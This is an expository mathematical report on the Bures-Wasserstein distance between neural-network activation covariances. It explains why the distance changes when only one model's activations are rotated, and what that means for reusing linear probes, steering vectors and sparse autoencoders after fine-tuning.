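# Bures-Wasserstein distance between activation covariances as a test of whether fine-tuning changes representations or only rotates them

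## Why would it matter whether a network's representations have changed or only rotated?

The Bures-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two covariance matrices are. It comes from optimal transport and quantum information theory, and researchers also use it to compare neural networks, such as one network before and after further training, by applying it to the covariances of their activations. Only some kinds of rotation leave the distance unchanged, although writers often describe it as unaffected by rotation in general. If all rotations left it unchanged, it would offer a direct test of whether training had changed what a network represents or only rotated the coordinate system it uses.

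### Activations, coordinates and covariance

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, mainly by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The list a layer produces for an input is the input's activation at that layer. A layer of width d produces d numbers, so an activation is a point in d-dimensional space, with one axis for each number. In language models, d is in the thousands. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses activations of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. Running n inputs through the network and stacking their activations at one layer as rows gives an activation matrix X with n rows and d columns.

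Fine-tuning trains an existing network further on new data, for example to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps its layers and widths. Running the same n inputs through it therefore gives a second matrix, Y, with the same shape as X, and each row of Y belongs to the same input as the corresponding row of X.

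Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and four inputs, A, B, C and D, have the activations (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Each coordinate averages zero over the four inputs (researchers usually subtract the averages first to ensure this), so its variance is its mean square, which is 2.5 for both. The covariance of the two coordinates is the mean of their product, which is 2. It is positive because the coordinates rise and fall together, and the plotted points form a cloud that stretches from lower left to upper right. The feature covariance XᵀX/n is a d-by-d matrix of these numbers, with 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it. It describes the size, shape and tilt of the cloud, but not which input produced which point. The n-by-n Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of activations, so it records how similar each pair of inputs is in the layer's representation.

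An orthogonal transformation multiplies every activation by a d-by-d matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. This report calls any such transformation a "rotation", including reflections and reorderings of the coordinates. For example, a quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so input A moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Both variances stay at 2.5, but the covariance becomes −2, so the cloud now leans the other way. The Gram matrix does not change, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

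### A rotation that the next weights undo

Rotating the activations of a network need not affect its output, provided that the weights change to match. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, demonstrates this in a few lines of code. Take a network of two linear layers, in which an input x becomes the hidden activation h = xV, and the output is y = hW. Replace V with VQ, so that the hidden activation becomes hQ, and replace W with QᵀW. The output is then

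(hQ)(QᵀW) = h(QQᵀ)W = hW,

which is the old output, for every input and every rotation Q.

In the two-coordinate layer, let W be the column (3, 1). Input A gives 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. After the quarter turn, its activation is (−1, 2) and the matching weights QᵀW are (−1, 3), which give 1 + 6 = 7 again. If the weights stayed at (3, 1), the rotated activation would give −3 + 2 = −1. The output therefore stays the same only because the weights compensate for the rotation. Han distinguishes this compensated rotation from a rotation of the activations alone, which generally changes the output.

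Han concludes that the coordinates of a hidden layer are arbitrary. This is exactly true for the linear network, but real layers also apply nonlinear functions, often to each coordinate separately, and these restrict which rotations the weights can absorb. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the main case is a rotation of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *ARO* (2026) points out that all the matrices that read from or write to the stream must then share the same Q.

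### Rotation or rearrangement

After fine-tuning, Y almost never equals X. There are two hypotheses about the difference.

Under *pure rotation*, Y = XQ for a single rotation Q. The fine-tuned model holds the same arrangement of inputs in new coordinates, so the distance between every pair of inputs is unchanged. Conversely, Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) note in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that if two centred representations have identical pairwise distances, some rotation maps one onto the other.

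Under *rearrangement*, no rotation carries X onto Y, because some distances between inputs have changed. Inputs that were separate in the base model may have merged, near neighbours may have moved apart, or the cloud may have stretched along some direction.

Fine-tuning probably involves some of both, so the useful question is how much of the movement a rotation accounts for. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found both cases in one study. One training objective erased content from the activations. Ordinary continued training displaced content without destroying it, and a rotation recovered only about half of that displacement. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes a similar distinction by measuring both the average change in direction of each activation and the change in the geometry between pairs. The second measurement shows whether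 the representations moved together or rearranged relative to each other.

An author who writes "drift" could mean either a changed representation or a rotated one. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) gives the neuroscience definition, which is a lasting change in the neural representation of a task while performance on the task stays the same. Researchers who study fine-tuning use the word more loosely, for almost any movement of the activations.

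### What is at stake for probes, steering vectors and autoencoders

Researchers build several kinds of tool on a model's activations, and most of these tools assume fixed coordinates. The simplest is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score hw from an activation h and a column of weights w. Developers use probes for tasks such as flagging harmful requests. Tsatsos explains that reusing an old probe is appealing because developers would otherwise have to collect labelled prompts, extract activations and fit a new probe for every new version of a model.

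Suppose inputs A and C are harmful requests, B and D are harmless, and a probe on the base model has weights (1, −1), where a positive score means "harmful". The table shows the results of applying this probe, unchanged, after a quarter turn and after a fine-tuning that merges A with B and C with D.

| Input | Base activation | Score | After rotation | Score | After merging | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
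| A (harmful) | (2, 1) | 1 | (−1, 2) | −3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| B (harmless) | (1, 2) | −1 | (−2, 1) | −3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| C (harmful) | (−1, −2) | 1 | (2, −1) | 3 | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0 |
| D (harmless) | (−2, −1) | −1 | (1, −2) | 3 | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0 |

The old probe no longer works in either case. After the rotation, it classifies only two of the four inputs correctly, which is chance level. Because the rotation is reversible, changing the probe's weights to Qᵀw, here (1, 1), restores the original scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1. After the merging, A and B have the same activation but different labels, so no classifier can tell them apart from their activations.

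A steering vector fails in a similar way. It is a direction v that an operator adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. In the linear network above, adding (1, 0) to the hidden activation raises the output by 3. In the rotated network, whose next weights are (−1, 3), adding the same vector lowers the output by 1. The correct vector for the rotated network is vQ, or (0, 1), which raises the output by 3.

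A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Its encoder and decoder both depend on the coordinates of the activations. In the notation of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the encoder computes σ(hW_enc + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function, and the decoder reconstructs h from the result. To use the autoencoder on a rotated model, one would multiply the activations by Qᵀ before the encoder and multiply the reconstruction by Q afterwards. Without that step, the autoencoder can fail completely. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied autoencoders across networks with different random initializations. At most internal layers, they reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would, until a fitted rotation aligned the coordinates.

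A tool built on the original model's representations is easier to repair if fine-tuning has only rotated them, because the rotation can be estimated by running unlabelled text through both models. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 sentences to fit a rotation between different models and then folded it into the probe's weights, so the corrected probe still needs only one dot product per input. If the arrangement of the representations has changed, a single rotation cannot correct for it, and the repair may require a more flexible map, new labels, or a different layer where the content still exists.

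The performance of a tool built on the base model isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning changed the representations or only rotated them. In Tsatsos's experiments, the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts moved by 17° to 35°, yet the base model's probe still separated them about as well as before. Successful retraining doesn't prove that the arrangement stayed the same either. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that retrained probes regained nearly all the accuracy that the old ones had lost to fine-tuning. The information was therefore still present, but a linear probe could recover it equally well from a cloud of activations that had stretched or sheared.

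The same ambiguity affects research that uses these tools for measurement. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a base model's autoencoder to fine-tuned versions and treats any change in its output as a genuine shift in representation, because the autoencoder is fixed. But a rotation would also change the output of a fixed autoencoder, while leaving every distance between inputs intact. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also applies an autoencoder to fine-tuned activations, in a model that matches images with text, and interprets the rise in unexplained variance as a sign that fine-tuning alters the basis of the representation space. An autoencoder's error cannot distinguish a rotation from a change in the distances between inputs, since either can produce it.

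### Why ignore rotations but not every linear map?

The argument for comparing networks with measures that ignore rotation goes back to Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They also had to deal with compensated changes other than rotations, because any invertible matrix A can take the place of Q. If hA replaces h and A⁻¹W replaces W, the output stays the same, even if A stretches one direction a thousandfold and shrinks another. Some measures therefore ignore every invertible linear map. One example is canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the most correlated directions in two sets of data.

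Kornblith and colleagues thought it too permissive to ignore all invertible linear maps, partly because of a theorem. If a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, then a measure that ignores all such maps gives the same result for every such representation. With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, for example, one can nearly always find an invertible matrix A that maps one network's activations X exactly onto the other's, Y, whatever the two networks have learned. A rotation can do this only if the distances between the inputs' activations are the same in both networks, because rotations preserve distances.

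Their other reasons concern scale. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the axes changes what a network learns early and what it may never learn. Rotating the inputs of a linear network does not affect the course of training. Networks with different random starts also develop similar directions of greatest variance, and hence similar distances between examples. A measure that is unaffected by any invertible map discards this information. In the four-input example, such a measure would not change if fine-tuning shrank the gap between A and B to a thousandth of its size, even though a little noise could then hide the difference.

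Kornblith and colleagues also proposed ignoring uniform rescaling, and arrived at centred kernel alignment (CKA), the cosine between two centred Gram matrices. To test it, they trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starts and tried to match each layer in one network with its counterpart in another by similarity alone. Matches based on CKA were correct 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for the two versions of canonical correlation analysis. This is strong evidence for CKA in that setting but weaker evidence for rotation invariance itself, because the same score without its normalisation for scale also ignores rotations and was correct only 22.2% of the time. On transformers, where all layers had equal width, every measure did reasonably well.

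The 2019 argument also relies on random initialization. Two networks that start from unrelated weights can't be expected to use the same coordinates, so a measure that compares them has to ignore the mismatch. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates, and whether fine-tuning rotates them is an empirical question. A rotation-invariant measure can show whether the arrangement of inputs has changed between the two models, but it will miss a pure rotation, even one large enough to disable every probe built on the base model.

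## What does the Bures-Wasserstein distance measure?

The Bures-Wasserstein distance between two covariance matrices is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points in a cloud of activations can move to change the cloud's covariance from one matrix to the other. Finding it is a problem in optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

From here on, A is the feature covariance of the base model and B is that of the fine-tuned model. The four inputs in the earlier example were also labeled A to D, so we now refer to them by their coordinates, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).

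### The cheapest pairing of two clouds

A coupling is a plan for moving one cloud of points onto another. It specifies how much of the weight at each starting point goes to each destination, and its cost is the average squared distance travelled. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the square root of the lowest cost that any coupling achieves:

W₂² = min E‖h − k‖²

Here h is a point in the first cloud, k is its partner in the second, and E is the average over all pairs.

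The rows of X and Y are paired by input, and the root-mean-square distance between paired rows is the raw displacement. This pairing is only one of the possible couplings, so W₂ can't exceed the raw displacement but may be much smaller. Suppose fine-tuning swapped the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) and left the other two activations unchanged. The squared raw displacement would be 1, but W₂ would be zero because the activations would still occupy the same four points.

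Searching for the best coupling is slow: the classical algorithms take on the order of n³ log n steps for n points, according to *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues, 2026). The search is unnecessary for Gaussian distributions, which are bell-shaped and completely determined by their mean and covariance.

### Deriving the formula

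Start with two centred clouds. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

E‖h − k‖² = tr A + tr B − 2 E(h·k).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr A and tr B are the total variances of the two clouds. The coupling affects only the last term, the average dot product between partners, and the optimal coupling maximizes that term.

Peyré (2026), in *Bures' distance and square roots of covariances*, gives a short proof of how large it can be. Let T be a symmetric matrix that stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes, each by a positive factor. The axes are its eigenvectors and the factors are its eigenvalues. The square root T^½ has the same eigenvectors and the square roots of the eigenvalues, and T^−½ is the inverse of T^½. The squared length of hT^½ − kT^−½ can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

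2 h·k ≤ hThᵀ + kT⁻¹kᵀ.

Averaging over any coupling turns this into

2 E(h·k) ≤ tr(TA) + tr(T⁻¹B).

Every choice of T therefore puts a ceiling on the average dot product. A coupling reaches the ceiling if k = hT for every pair, because the squared length is then zero. The points hT have covariance TAT, so T must satisfy TAT = B. If A has an inverse, the solution is

T = A^−½ (A^½ B A^½)^½ A^−½.

With this T, both traces on the right of the inequality equal tr (A^½ B A^½)^½. The squared Bures-Wasserstein distance is therefore

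d² = tr A + tr B − 2 tr (A^½ B A^½)^½,

and the cheapest plan moves each point h to hT. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, reach the same formula by another route. They consider every table of covariances between the coordinates of h and those of k that is compatible with A and B, and find the one with the largest trace.

*Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (Ansari and Rüschendorf, 2026) shows that if the clouds are not centred, the mean squared distance between paired points under any coupling is the squared distance between the means plus the same quantity for the centred clouds. The full formula therefore adds ‖m₁ − m₂‖² to d², where m₁ and m₂ are the means. Centring the activations discards that term. For example, adding the same steering vector to every activation shifts the mean but doesn't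 change the covariance, so d between the original and steered activations is zero.

The formula for T requires an inverse of A, which does not exist if the activations have no variance in some direction. This always happens when the number of inputs is less than or equal to the number of coordinates. The distance formula contains no inverse, and Peyré extends the proof to these cases by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to both covariances and letting that multiple shrink to zero.

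### Cases that can be worked by hand

In one dimension, the covariances are just variances, σ₁² and σ₂². The formula becomes σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂, so

d² = (σ₁ − σ₂)².

The optimal map multiplies every activation by σ₂/σ₁.

The next simplest case is two covariance matrices that commute, meaning that AB = BA. They then share a set of eigenvectors, which are the perpendicular axes of both clouds, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. If the variances along axis i are λᵢ for the base model and μᵢ for the fine-tuned model, each axis is a separate one-dimensional problem, and

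d² = Σ (√λᵢ − √μᵢ)².

The sum pairs variances that belong to the same axis, whatever their rank in order of size.

The four-input cloud has a variance of 4.5 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.5 along the diagonal (1, −1). In the earlier example, fine-tuning merged the inputs into two points, (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). This left the variance of 4.5 unchanged and reduced the other to zero, so the squared distance is d² = (√0.5 − 0)² = 0.5. The table compares this with three other changes.

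| Change to the four activations | New variances of the two coordinates | New covariance | d² | Squared raw displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double both coordinates | 10 and 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Double the first coordinate only | 10 and 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Merge the inputs into two points | 2.25 and 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exchange (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling only the first coordinate tilts the axes of the cloud, so A and B no longer commute and the sum over shared axes does not apply. The matrix that doubles the first coordinate is symmetric, has positive eigenvalues 2 and 1, and turns A into B, so it is the optimal map T. The average squared movement is the variance of the first coordinate, 2.5.

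In the first three rows, the two distances agree because the change only scales the activations along perpendicular axes, which produces the new covariance with the least possible movement. Swapping the activations of two inputs changes the representation but not the covariance, so d is zero.

### Why compare square roots of covariances?

Measuring the size of the difference between the two covariance matrices would be simpler, but that difference is in squared units. If the standard deviation of a coordinate rises from 1 to 2 in one layer and from 10 to 11 in another, the distance d is 1 in both layers, but the variance rises by 3 in the first and by 21 in the second. As Peyré explains, a covariance records squared lengths, while its square root acts on lengths themselves.

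With several coordinates, there is a further complication. Let z be a random vector whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Then zA^½ has covariance A. But zUB^½ has covariance B for every rotation U, because rotating z leaves its covariance unchanged. Many different matrices can thus generate the same cloud shape, and a fair comparison has to choose the version of B^½ that lies closest to A^½. Bhatia and colleagues prove that doing so gives the Bures-Wasserstein distance:

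d = min over rotations U of ‖A^½ − UB^½‖

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. If A and B commute, the best U is the identity, and d is the size of the difference between the two square roots. For the cloud with its first coordinate doubled, the squared difference is about 2.70 without a rotation and 2.5 with the best one. In general, the size of the difference without a rotation is at most √2 times the Bures-Wasserstein distance.

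The rotation U in this formula turns the vector z before B^½ gives the cloud its shape, so rotating the fine-tuned model's activations can still change d.

### What counts as a large change?

Fine-tuning may change a covariance only slightly, and an approximation then shows which changes the distance weights most. Let dΣ = B − A be a small change, written in coordinates that follow the eigenvectors of A, whose eigenvalues are λᵢ. The optimal map is then close to the identity, so write it as T = I + H, with H small. Ignoring terms in H², the condition TAT = B becomes

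HA + AH = dΣ.

This is called a Lyapunov equation, and its solution has the entries Hᵢⱼ = dΣᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). Each point h moves by hH, and averaging the squared movement gives

d² ≈ ½ Σ |dΣᵢⱼ|² / (λᵢ + λⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. Bhatia and colleagues derive the same expression from the geometry of the space of covariance matrices. Malagò, Montrucchio and Pistone (2018), in *Wasserstein Riemannian Geometry of Gaussian Densities*, likewise obtain the local distance between Gaussians from a Lyapunov equation.

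Because of the denominator, a given change in variance adds more to d² along a direction where the activations vary little. In the four-input cloud, raising the variance of 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.005 to d², nine times as much as raising the variance of 4.5 to 4.6. A new covariance of 0.1 between the two diagonals adds 0.002.

By contrast, the same proportional change counts for more in a direction with higher variance. Raising a variance λ by a small fraction r adds about λr²/4 to the squared distance, so a 10% rise along the wide diagonal adds nine times as much as a 10% rise along the narrow one. If fine-tuning changes the variance in all directions by similar percentages, the directions with the most variance will dominate the distance. A feature with little variance can change by a large percentage and hardly affect the total.

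### A lower bound for activations that are not Gaussian

Part of the derivation holds even if the activations are not Gaussian. The ceiling on the average dot product used only the covariances, so under any coupling of two centred distributions with covariances A and B, the mean squared distance between paired points is at least d². The Gaussian assumption is needed only at the end, to ensure that the points hT have the same distribution as the second cloud and not just the same covariance. For other distributions, the formula therefore gives a lower bound on W₂, known as Gelbrich's bound, which Matthias Gelbrich published in 1990.

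*Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions* (Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues, 2026) states that, if A has an inverse, the bound equals the true distance only when the linear map T carries one distribution exactly onto the other. T does this for any two Gaussians, and more generally for two elliptical distributions, which are stretched versions of the same perfectly round distribution.

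Del Barrio and colleagues show that the bound is not always exact for stretched versions of the same shape, correcting a claim in earlier papers, including one of del Barrio's own. It can fail to be exact for a square, for example. Let z be uniform on a square, scaled to have variance 1 in each coordinate, and compare the stretched shapes zA^½ and zB^½. The optimal map T sends the first shape to zOB^½, where O is a rotation that depends on A and B. This matches the second shape only if O leaves the distribution of z unchanged. Any rotation would do so for a disc, but most rotations tilt a square.

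The gap between the bound and the true distance can be large. Ansari and Rüschendorf calculate it for elliptical distributions with different radial profiles, such as a Gaussian and a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces far more extreme values. If the two have the same mean and covariance, the bound is zero. Based on their figures for the simplest set of eigenvalues they consider, the true squared distance is then about 20% of the total variance in two dimensions, 33% in 100 dimensions and 40% in a million.

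Clusters can produce a similar gap. In *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024), a mixture of four Gaussians starts out identical to a single Gaussian. Its components then move apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed, and the formula gives zero throughout. In one dimension, if half the inputs have activation −1 and half have +1, the activations have the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian. If fine-tuning spread these clusters into that Gaussian, d would be zero, although the true W₂² is about 0.40.

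In a comparison of two models, a positive d shows, apart from sampling error, that the cloud of activations has changed by at least that much. A value of zero shows only that the covariances are equal, and the means too if the formula includes them. Del Barrio and colleagues propose a distance that detects more differences and always lies between Gelbrich's bound and W₂. It adds up the one-dimensional transport costs along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen to make the total as large as possible.

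### The names and the best-known application

The two halves of the name come from quantum theory and optimal transport. In quantum theory, a positive semidefinite matrix with trace one describes the state of a system. *Bures-Wasserstein geometry for positive-definite Hermitian matrices and their trace-one subset* (2020) credits Carl Helstrom and Donald Bures with introducing the distance as a measure of similarity between such states, Armin Uhlmann with working out its geometry, and Bhatia with the combined name. Bhatia and colleagues credit the formula for the transport problem to Olkin and Pukelsheim and to Dowson and Landau (1982).

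Machine-learning researchers know the formula best as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score for image generators. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They ran real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify images, and took the activations at its last pooling layer, which has 2,048 coordinates. FID is the squared distance between the means of the two sets of activations plus d² between their covariances. It is therefore a squared distance despite its name, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking whether each paper reports d or d².

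The name refers to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who introduced two well-known distances. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the one used in FID to a 1957 paper on couplings of probability distributions. The other, which compares curves, comes from his 1906 thesis.

Heusel and colleagues kept only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. In their tests, FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or other distortions to photographs of faces. FID became the usual measure for image generators, and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) uses the distance as a training objective.

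Later work has shown problems with comparing only means and covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out that the distance between a Gaussian and a distribution confined to a hypercube can be zero, and that a better encoder network would not fix this. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, also found that giving an image generator more sampling steps improved individual images according to a separate quality score but made FID worse.

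To find the reason, Lee and Kim used the transport map to measure how far the activations move along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The squared movements add up exactly to FID. In one comparison with an FID of 14.6, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the total. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the average generated image lay further towards the simple end than the average real one. This direction also accounted for two-thirds of the rise in FID with extra steps. The same breakdown works for any two activation covariances, and would show whether a large distance comes from many directions or mainly from one. If the activations were centred, though, it would not detect a shift in the average like this one.

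FID compares two sets of images in one fixed network, so both covariances refer to the same coordinates. When we compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, we keep the inputs fixed and change the network, so using the formula means assuming that each coordinate plays the same role in both models.

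## Does rotating the activations change the distance?

Applying the same rotation to both models' activations leaves the Bures-Wasserstein distance between their feature covariances unchanged, but rotating only one model's activations generally changes it. Fine-tuning that rotated a representation would rotate only the fine-tuned model's activations, so its distance from the base model would usually be positive even if nothing else had changed.

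Writers use "invariant to orthogonal transformations" to mean either that a distance stays the same when both representations undergo the same rotation, or that it stays the same when either one is rotated separately. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, specifies the first meaning by calling the distance "invariant to common orthogonal transformations", and checks it by applying one rotation at every checkpoint of a training run. Han uses the second, stricter definition. The Bures-Wasserstein distance meets that definition when computed between Gram matrices, but not when computed between feature covariances.

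### Rotating both models or only one

Rotating the activations X to XQ turns the covariance A into QᵀAQ, whose square root is QᵀA^½Q. If the same Q also acts on the fine-tuned model, the matrix inside the distance formula becomes

(QᵀA^½Q)(QᵀBQ)(QᵀA^½Q) = Qᵀ(A^½BA^½)Q.

Applying the same rotation Q to both sets of activations turns (A^½BA^½)^½ into Qᵀ(A^½BA^½)^½Q, which has the same trace. The traces of A and B don't change either, so d is the same. In terms of optimal transport, rotating both sets together preserves the distance between every pair of points, so every coupling has the same mean squared distance as before.

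Now suppose that fine-tuning is a pure rotation, Y = XQ. Then B = QᵀAQ, the total variance stays the same, and

d² = 2 tr A − 2 tr (A^½QᵀAQA^½)^½.

Bhatia and colleagues prove that d is zero only if the two covariances are equal, which here means QᵀAQ = A. If the variances along the principal axes of the cloud (the eigenvectors of A) all differ, this holds only for rotations that flip the cloud along some of those axes. If several axes have equal variance, it also holds for any rotation among them. Every other rotation gives a positive distance.

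### A cloud turned through an angle

In two dimensions the distance has a simple formula. Let the base model's cloud have variance a along one axis and b along the perpendicular axis, and let fine-tuning turn it through an angle θ. We need the trace of the square root of M = A^½BA^½. If M has eigenvalues p and q, then

(√p + √q)² = p + q + 2√(pq) = tr M + 2√(det M).

The determinant of M is (ab)². Its trace equals tr(AB), which works out as a² + b² − (a − b)² sin²θ. Adding 2ab completes the square, and the distance is

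d² = 2(a + b) − 2√((a + b)² − (a − b)² sin²θ).

The table gives the results for a = 4 and b = 1. The Procrustes distance is what remains of the raw displacement after the best single rotation of one model's activations onto the other's, so it is zero for any pure rotation.

| Angle | d² between feature covariances | Squared raw displacement | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
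| 45° | 0.94 | 2.93 | 0 |
| 90° | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 20 | 0 |

At 90° the two axes exchange variances, and summing over the shared axes gives the same result, (2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. At 180° every activation moves to the opposite side of the origin, the farthest a rotation can move it, but the covariance is the same as at the start.

If a = b, the term in sin²θ vanishes and d is zero at every angle, because turning a round cloud doesn't change its shape. At the other extreme, if b = 0, the formula becomes d² = 2a(1 − |cos θ|), which equals the squared raw displacement for angles up to 90°. How much of a rotation shows up in the distance therefore depends on how unequal the variances are. For small angles, in radians,

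d² ≈ θ²(a − b)²/(a + b),

while the squared raw displacement is about θ²(a + b). With variances of 4 and 1, d² is 36% of the squared displacement. With variances of 1.1 and 1, it is only 0.2%. A small distance between feature covariances therefore doesn't rule out a large rotation among directions of similar variance.

The four-input cloud from the earlier sections has variances of 4.5 and 0.5 along its diagonals. Rotating it by a quarter turn gives d² = 4, eight times the 0.5 from merging the inputs into two points. Yet the rotation only required correcting the old probe, while the merging made harmful and harmless requests impossible to tell apart. Ranking the two changes by this distance would therefore put them in the wrong order by information lost.

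Some researchers simplify the formula by using only the variance of each coordinate and ignoring the covariances between coordinates. *AEGIS* (2026), which penalizes drift during the fine-tuning of models that control robots, does this at every layer. Unlike the full distance, this shortcut can change when both clouds are rotated together. In the four-input example, the quarter turn changes only the covariance of the two coordinates, so the shortcut gives zero instead of 4. If we turn both clouds by 45°, so that their diagonals lie along the coordinate axes, the variances are 4.5 and 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.5 and 4.5 after it, and the shortcut gives 4.

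### Feature covariances and Gram matrices

The Bures-Wasserstein formula applies to any two positive semidefinite matrices of the same size, including the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Rotating either model's activations leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so the distance between the Gram matrices stays the same. Harvey and colleagues proved that this distance is the Procrustes distance. They call the result a duality because aligning the two sets of activations gives the same number as comparing their tables of similarities between inputs, which requires no alignment.

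A parallel result holds for feature covariances. With all matrices divided by n, the two statements are:

d(XᵀX/n, YᵀY/n) = min over U of ‖X − UY‖/√n

d(XXᵀ/n, YYᵀ/n) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖/√n

Here U is an n-by-n orthogonal matrix that mixes inputs, so each row of UY is a weighted combination of the activations of all the inputs. Q is a d-by-d orthogonal matrix that mixes features, which is what "rotation" has meant so far.

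The proofs use the nuclear norm ‖M‖₊, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. For a square matrix M, ‖M‖₊ is the largest value of tr(MQ) over all orthogonal Q. Peyré explains this by writing the trace in the singular directions of M, where it becomes a sum of singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of an orthogonal matrix. No such entry exceeds one, and some Q makes them all equal to one.

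For the Gram matrices, multiply out the squared difference:

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ).

The best Q reduces this to ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊. The singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other preserves its nonzero eigenvalues: if RSv = λv for a nonzero λ, then Sv is an eigenvector of SR with the same eigenvalue. So XᵀYYᵀX has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XXᵀYYᵀ = KL, and hence as K^½LK^½. This gives

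‖XᵀY‖₊ = tr (K^½LK^½)^½.

Since ‖X‖² = tr K and ‖Y‖² = tr L, the minimum is exactly the squared Bures-Wasserstein distance between K and L.

The proof for feature covariances is the same with inputs and features exchanged. The maximum of tr(UYXᵀ) is ‖YXᵀ‖₊. The singular values of YXᵀ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XYᵀYXᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀXYᵀY = n²AB. So ‖YXᵀ‖₊ equals n tr (A^½BA^½)^½, and dividing the minimum squared distance by n gives d²(A, B).

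Both squared distances therefore start from the same total variance and subtract different terms. The entries of YXᵀ are dot products between the fine-tuned activation of one input and the base activation of another, so they are meaningful only if the two models share coordinates. The entries of XᵀY measure how each coordinate of the base model varies with each coordinate of the fine-tuned model over the same inputs, so the rows must match but the models don't need to share coordinates. Harvey and colleagues point out that the Gram version can also compare networks of different widths, with the same result as padding the narrower activations with zeros.

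The difference shows up clearly when we apply both distances to the four inputs. All the entries in the table are squared.

| Change | Between feature covariances | Between Gram matrices | Raw displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Merge the inputs into two points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exchange (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither distance bounds the other, but both are at most the raw displacement, since U and Q can be the identity. When two inputs are exchanged, the distance between feature covariances is zero because U can swap the two rows back. No rotation of features can undo that exchange without also moving the other two inputs.

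Han took activations from the twelfth layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 896 coordinates per layer, and gradually rotated a copy of them to a random orientation. The squared displacement per input between the original and the copy rose from zero to about 700,000, while CKA and a loss based on normalised Gram matrices did not change at any angle.

### The rotation inside the formula

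The confusion over invariance probably owes something to the formula itself, which contains a minimization over rotations:

d = min over U of ‖A^½ − UB^½‖.

As the previous section explained, U rotates the random vector z that generates the cloud, so it multiplies B^½ on the left and leaves the covariance B unchanged. It does not rotate the fine-tuned model's activations to match the base model's. Rotating the activations multiplies B^½ on the right instead, giving B^½Q and a different covariance, QᵀBQ. The side on which each rotation appears depends on whether a paper writes vectors as rows or columns. Ansari and Rüschendorf write them as columns, so in their notation the rotation that preserves the covariance is on the right.

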